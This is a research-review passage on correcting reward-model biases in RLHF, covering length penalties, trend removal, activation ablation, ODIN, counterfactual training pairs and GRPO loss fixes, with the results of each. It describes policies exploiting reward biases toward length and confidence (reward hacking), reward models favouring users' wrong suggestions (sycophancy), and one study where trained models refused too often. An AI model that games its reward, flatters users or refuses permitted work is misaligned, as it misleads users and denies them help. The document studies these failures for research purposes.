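| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Relocated bias |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit uses the same answers in every row, and their features are uncorrelated. On random pairs of these answers, the correction raises the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. A developer who saw that improvement would adopt the correction in all four cases, but the policy would get worse in two of them.

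In models B and C, longer answers are less confident, so the corrected policy gives shorter, more confident answers. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls along with length. Lamparth and colleagues' definition seems too strict, because it counts any change in a spurious feature, even a decrease, as relocation. A correction that reduced both length and unwarranted confidence would therefore not qualify as a clean fix.

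### What the trained policy adds

The sufficiency theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they also have the distributions of the same quantities under π and π′ and know which features are spurious. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta J$, which are both averages over the two policies' answers. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure.

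Measuring the bias requires both the corrected policy and the one training would have produced without the correction. In the example, the corrected policy's average confidence and accuracy are 1 for all four reference models, so those averages alone would not distinguish the outcomes. The outcomes differ in the uncorrected policy.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring bias with a short training run or best-of-N selection, using at least two reference models of different origins and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. When they penalised length in a training run, average stated confidence also rose, from 0.80 to 0.84. A training run can show effects that no test of the reward model could, including those of the KL penalty and the loss. Because it combines these effects, it can't identify the source of a bias unless the runs being compared differ in only one component.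 Measuring $\Delta J$ also requires the true reward, which for open-ended requests means collecting new human judgements on both policies' answers.

### How far the result reaches

The insufficiency theorem is an existence proof that works by varying the reference model. Anyone who takes that model into account can tell the four cases apart, and developers usually know which model they are about to train. In the example, they could predict the change in confidence by measuring how length and confidence correlate in the reference model's own answers. When training is light, the same rule holds approximately for features with any distribution, if the correlation is measured within prompts.

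Lamparth and colleagues accept a version of this point. If the audit answers come from the reference model and β is known, researchers can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. They warn that this method fails when the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely writes. In the example, 1,000 reweighted answers are worth about 135 answers from the corrected policy at β = 1, and less than one at β = 0.5.

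The sufficiency theorem has limits too. It covers only the listed features. If the researchers had not measured confidence, model B would have looked like a real fix and model C like an overcorrection. The theorem also uses averages. If a policy becomes 10 points more confident on its wrong answers and 10 points less confident on an equal number of right ones, average confidence stays the same even though its confidence has become less trustworthy. Finally, a partly useful feature such as length does not count as spurious, so a bias that moves to it goes unrecorded.

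### When benchmark scores predict the policy

Malik and colleagues tested how much these concerns matter in practice and found that a reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N selection. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B, an open model that had not yet had preference training. Across seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Best-of-N can only pick from answers that the model already writes, so the policy's answers stay close to its usual ones.

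In PPO training, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided that the reward models suited the policy being trained.

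Reward models that were poorly matched to the policy did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores. The largest drop came when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap for mismatched starting models.

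The insufficiency theorem allows this kind of failure, since a reward model's benchmark score stays the same whichever policy it trains. The failure doesn't confirm the theorem's particular mechanism, because nobody measured whether a bias had moved from one feature to another. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar problem with the original RewardBench, where higher scores among top reward models went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

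## Can the bias be corrected?

Developers can often reduce a known bias, but correcting a learned reward may also remove something useful or push the policy towards a different fault. Most published corrections target response length, which is easy to measure and which reward models often overvalue. Some adjust the reward model's output score, and others change the model's activations, architecture or training data.

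### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction subtracts from the reward for every extra token. Singhal and colleagues tried this in PPO training with Llama-7B, on the same three datasets used to test length balancing. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO and 59 before training. A simulated judge preferred the penalised model's answers to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

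Training for length seems to have also changed the answers in other ways that the judge preferred, perhaps by making them more descriptive. When the researchers replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, the trained model beat the starting model on 64% of RLCD prompts, about the same as with the learned reward (63%). Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 52% of the time, even though those answers were longer still. A length penalty may therefore discourage the other improvements too.

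### Removing the length trend

A fixed penalty suits some reward models better than others, because they score on different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate how each reward model's scores vary with length and subtract that trend:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(|y|)$$

Here $\hat r(|y|)$ is the reward the model typically gives to answers of length $|y|$. The method estimates it by fitting a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, then refitting with less weight on outliers. Suppose 500-character answers score 1.0 on average and 2,000-character answers score 1.6. A 500-character answer that scores 1.5 is 0.5 above the trend, while a 2,000-character answer that scores 1.9 is only 0.3 above it, so the correction reverses their order. The method needs no labels or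 training, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. A fixed penalty reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.209, and removing the trend reduced it to 0.023. Average accuracy rose by 2.93 points, according to Lamparth and colleagues. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from combining the two corrections. Five models got worse, by about a point at most.

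The correction also helped in policy training. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gemma2-9b-it, pairing each with two reward models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they scored five answers that another team had already sampled from the model to be trained, then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Correcting the rewards raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, compared with uncorrected rewards. A fixed penalty produced much of this gain. In one Llama pairing, the win rate was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with the trend removed. DPO also lowered the models' average score on eight ability benchmarks, and both corrections recovered part of the loss.

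The method assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 points for an extra 100 words of detail that people value at 0.2. The right correction is 0.3, but the method subtracts the full 0.5, so the corrected reward includes nothing for the useful detail. We can't tell from scores and lengths alone how much of the increase reflects better quality.

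RewardBench may not fit the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. If it did, subtracting exactly the trend should work best, but Lamparth and colleagues note that accuracy was highest when Huang and colleagues subtracted about 1.4 times the trend. The benchmark's correct answers may therefore tend to be shorter, and some of the gain may come from that.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

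Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the final score. To find the direction that represents length, they take the average activations for long correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems and subtract the average for short correct answers to the same problems. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$, and the correction removes the part of each answer's activations $h$ that lies along it:

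$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the final score no longer depends on that direction. Unlike a length penalty, this method can target features that are hard to count, such as hedging.

Removing the length direction was tested as a correction on five reward models. The oldest favored long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The correction reduced both biases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 answers, the correction improved the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

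The right strength of correction varies between models. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether the model had identified the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Qwen-based model. In Skywork-V2-8B, removing them lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half left it unchanged. That model's preference for confidence evidently contained information about correctness.

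The method did not work well for sycophancy. Even on questions the reward models could answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse.

Explicit criteria may give developers better control. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from a weighted list of behaviours and fits the weights to preferences. A language model supplied the preferences, guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight is visible, developers can change it, or require every undesirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or less. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions, but this method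 works only for behaviours on the list.

### Separating quality from length

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues train the sum of the two to predict people's choices. Extra terms in the loss strengthen the length output's correlation with the number of tokens and weaken the quality output's. Policy training then uses only the quality output.

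"ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" trained a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, starting from Vicuna-7B and using about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.01 for the quality output, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy was 69.2% compared with 70.1%. With both PPO and a simpler algorithm, policies trained on the quality output scored higher with GPT-4 as the judge than ordinary policies with answers of similar length. Eight students also preferred the answers from policies trained on the quality output to those from models trained with a length penalty.

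A reward model can still favor longer answers when the correlation between its scores and length is near zero. In the test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs. The new model was right in 82.4% of those pairs and in 45.4% of the others, so it chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The training loss measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

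Later attempts to reproduce the benefit have had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues describe two in which the method did no better than an ordinary reward model. However, one did not compare answers of equal length, and the other produced a policy worse than its starting model, which may mean that the training failed. One of those teams kept the length output but let the prompt determine its weight, since some requests call for long answers. A GPT-4o judge preferred that policy's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and the rest were ties.

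### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also add comparisons between an answer and a counterfactual, which is a version of that answer with only one feature changed, such as length or correctness. The confidence pairs that Leng and colleagues added to their reward model's training data worked this way.

Lamparth and colleagues summarise three other methods that change the training pairs. RRM, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, recombines prompts and answers so that features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting the label. CDA, from Kim and colleagues in 2026, adds counterfactual pairs, and so does CROME, from Srivastava and colleagues in the same year, with a language model identifying which features should matter. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for length, for the trained policies:

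| Method | Policy | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9b-it | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| CDA | OpenLLaMA-3B | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| CROME | Gemma-2-9b-it | 52.4% | 59.9% |

These gains are large, although each comes from a single policy model and the papers give no margins of error. As a side effect, RRM lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%. CROME's reward model also picked refusals of harmless requests slightly more often (by 0.1 to 0.7 points) when used to choose among sampled answers.

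### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues ran a training experiment to see whether correcting one bias could make another worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The runs with no penalty were the control. Each setting had four random seeds, making 12 runs of 600 steps each. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, which has factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, which is multiple choice.

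| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the heavier penalty, the model was wrong more often and more confident. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this damage and concluded that the penalty had worked.

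Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure on the policy shifted from writing longer answers to sounding more confident. This is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models already favour confident answers. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, dropping a ten-token hedge saves 0.8 points, nearly as much as the reward gap for a 70 to 30 preference.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence had a larger effect on the reward among the trained model's answers. The heavier penalty may simply have been too strong. Unpenalised training lengthened answers by 12 tokens, and this penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than they were originally.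 The lighter penalty returned answers almost to their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were not clearly distinguishable from chance, although four seeds may be too few to detect a small effect.

The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment didn't measure whether people preferred the shorter answers for ordinary requests. It did measure sycophancy, which did not change significantly.

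Other work suggests that the side effects of a length penalty are hard to predict. In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty in PPO training with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused too often, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure whether models trained without the penalty refused less.

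### Two corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the trend removal of Huang and colleagues and the activation method of Fein and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the corrections. The win rates compare the corrected choice with the uncorrected one on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, so 50% means no difference.

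| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length before correction | Win rate, trend removed | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the trend helped two of the five reward models, hurt two and left one about the same. Removing the direction helped four, but caused the largest loss in the table for the fifth, the Allen AI model. On 807 mathematics problems, removing the trend lowered the Allen AI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, while removing the direction barely changed it.

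The Allen AI model was the only one that preferred shorter answers before the correction. Removing the direction weakened its correlation with length from −0.06 to −0.01, but its choices got worse. Apparently, either some of its preference for short answers was justified or the correction removed something else of value.

These results don't overturn the gains that Huang and colleagues reported. All five win rates for trend removal are within 2 points of 50%, and the re-test used the method's standard settings without tuning them to each reward model. Huang and colleagues trained policies with older reward models that had strong length biases, and found that trend removal helped most where the bias was strongest. Trend removal fits the trend across answers to all prompts, whereas the activation method learns from long and short answers to the same prompt, which is closer to the choice in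 this test. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the activation paper and the re-test, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

The re-test can't show whether any bias moved to other features of the chosen answers, because the researchers didn't measure those features. The losses could equally come from removing too much of the preference for length.

### What 30 papers left unmeasured

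Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting bias in preference learning. In five, they found that a measure of true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these, Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues, comes from the re-test. Another 12 reported better results from trained policies or from best-of-N selection. The other 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers or did not isolate it. None of the 30 reported enough about the policy's other features to rule out relocation.

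If a judge prefers the corrected policy's answers, the correction probably helped, even if nobody checked for overconfidence. It could also have done some hidden harm, but the missing measurements are not evidence that it did. Most of these papers also appeared before Lamparth and colleagues proposed measuring such features in both the corrected and the uncorrected policy.

The count of five needs similar care, because a bad result in one setting is enough to put a work in that group. The group includes the activation method, even though it improved four of the five reward models. It also includes a length penalty for DPO by Park and colleagues (2024), which lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Changes at other values and on another task were within the margin of error.

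### Corrections to a formula

Errors in a training formula are easier to check, because researchers know the gradient that the formula is supposed to follow. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, write three versions of the policy loss as one expression in which only a weight $f$ differs:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i f(y_i)\,S_i, \qquad f = \begin{cases}\mu/|y_i| & \text{GRPO}\\ 1 & \text{DAPO}\\ \mu & \text{Dr. GRPO}\end{cases}$$

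As before, $S_i$ is the sum of the clipped terms over an answer's tokens, and μ is the average length in the group. Only GRPO's $f$ depends on the length of the individual answer, so both alternatives remove the length bias within a group. This result holds for every model and prompt, and confirming it doesn't require training a policy.

Algebra can't predict whether the corrected formula will produce a better model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and compared average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

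| Model size | GRPO | DAPO's averaging | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.9% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| 3 billion | 42.8% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

Removing the length bias barely changed accuracy. The best results came from λ-GRPO, which lets the weight depend on length again and learns during training whether to favour long or short answers. Reweighting questions by difficulty also raised scores without bringing training closer to the exact gradient. Preference-matching regularisation has a provably correct target, but it needed a further change to keep the text fluent.

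Correcting the formula also does not fix faults in the reward. If a reward model overvalues length, an optimiser that follows the exact gradient will still make answers longer.

Developers have no exact target to compare a learned reward with, so they have to test corrections by experiment. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying a correction at several strengths and measuring the quality of each resulting policy. If a partial correction improves the policy and the full one makes it worse, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably gave the reward model useful information. Each strength needs its own policy and, for open-ended requests, new judgements of that policy's answers. The GRPO runs with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points are a rough version of this test. Neither penalty improved TriviaQA accuracy, but trivia accuracy is a poor measure of whether shorter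 replies to ordinary requests are better.
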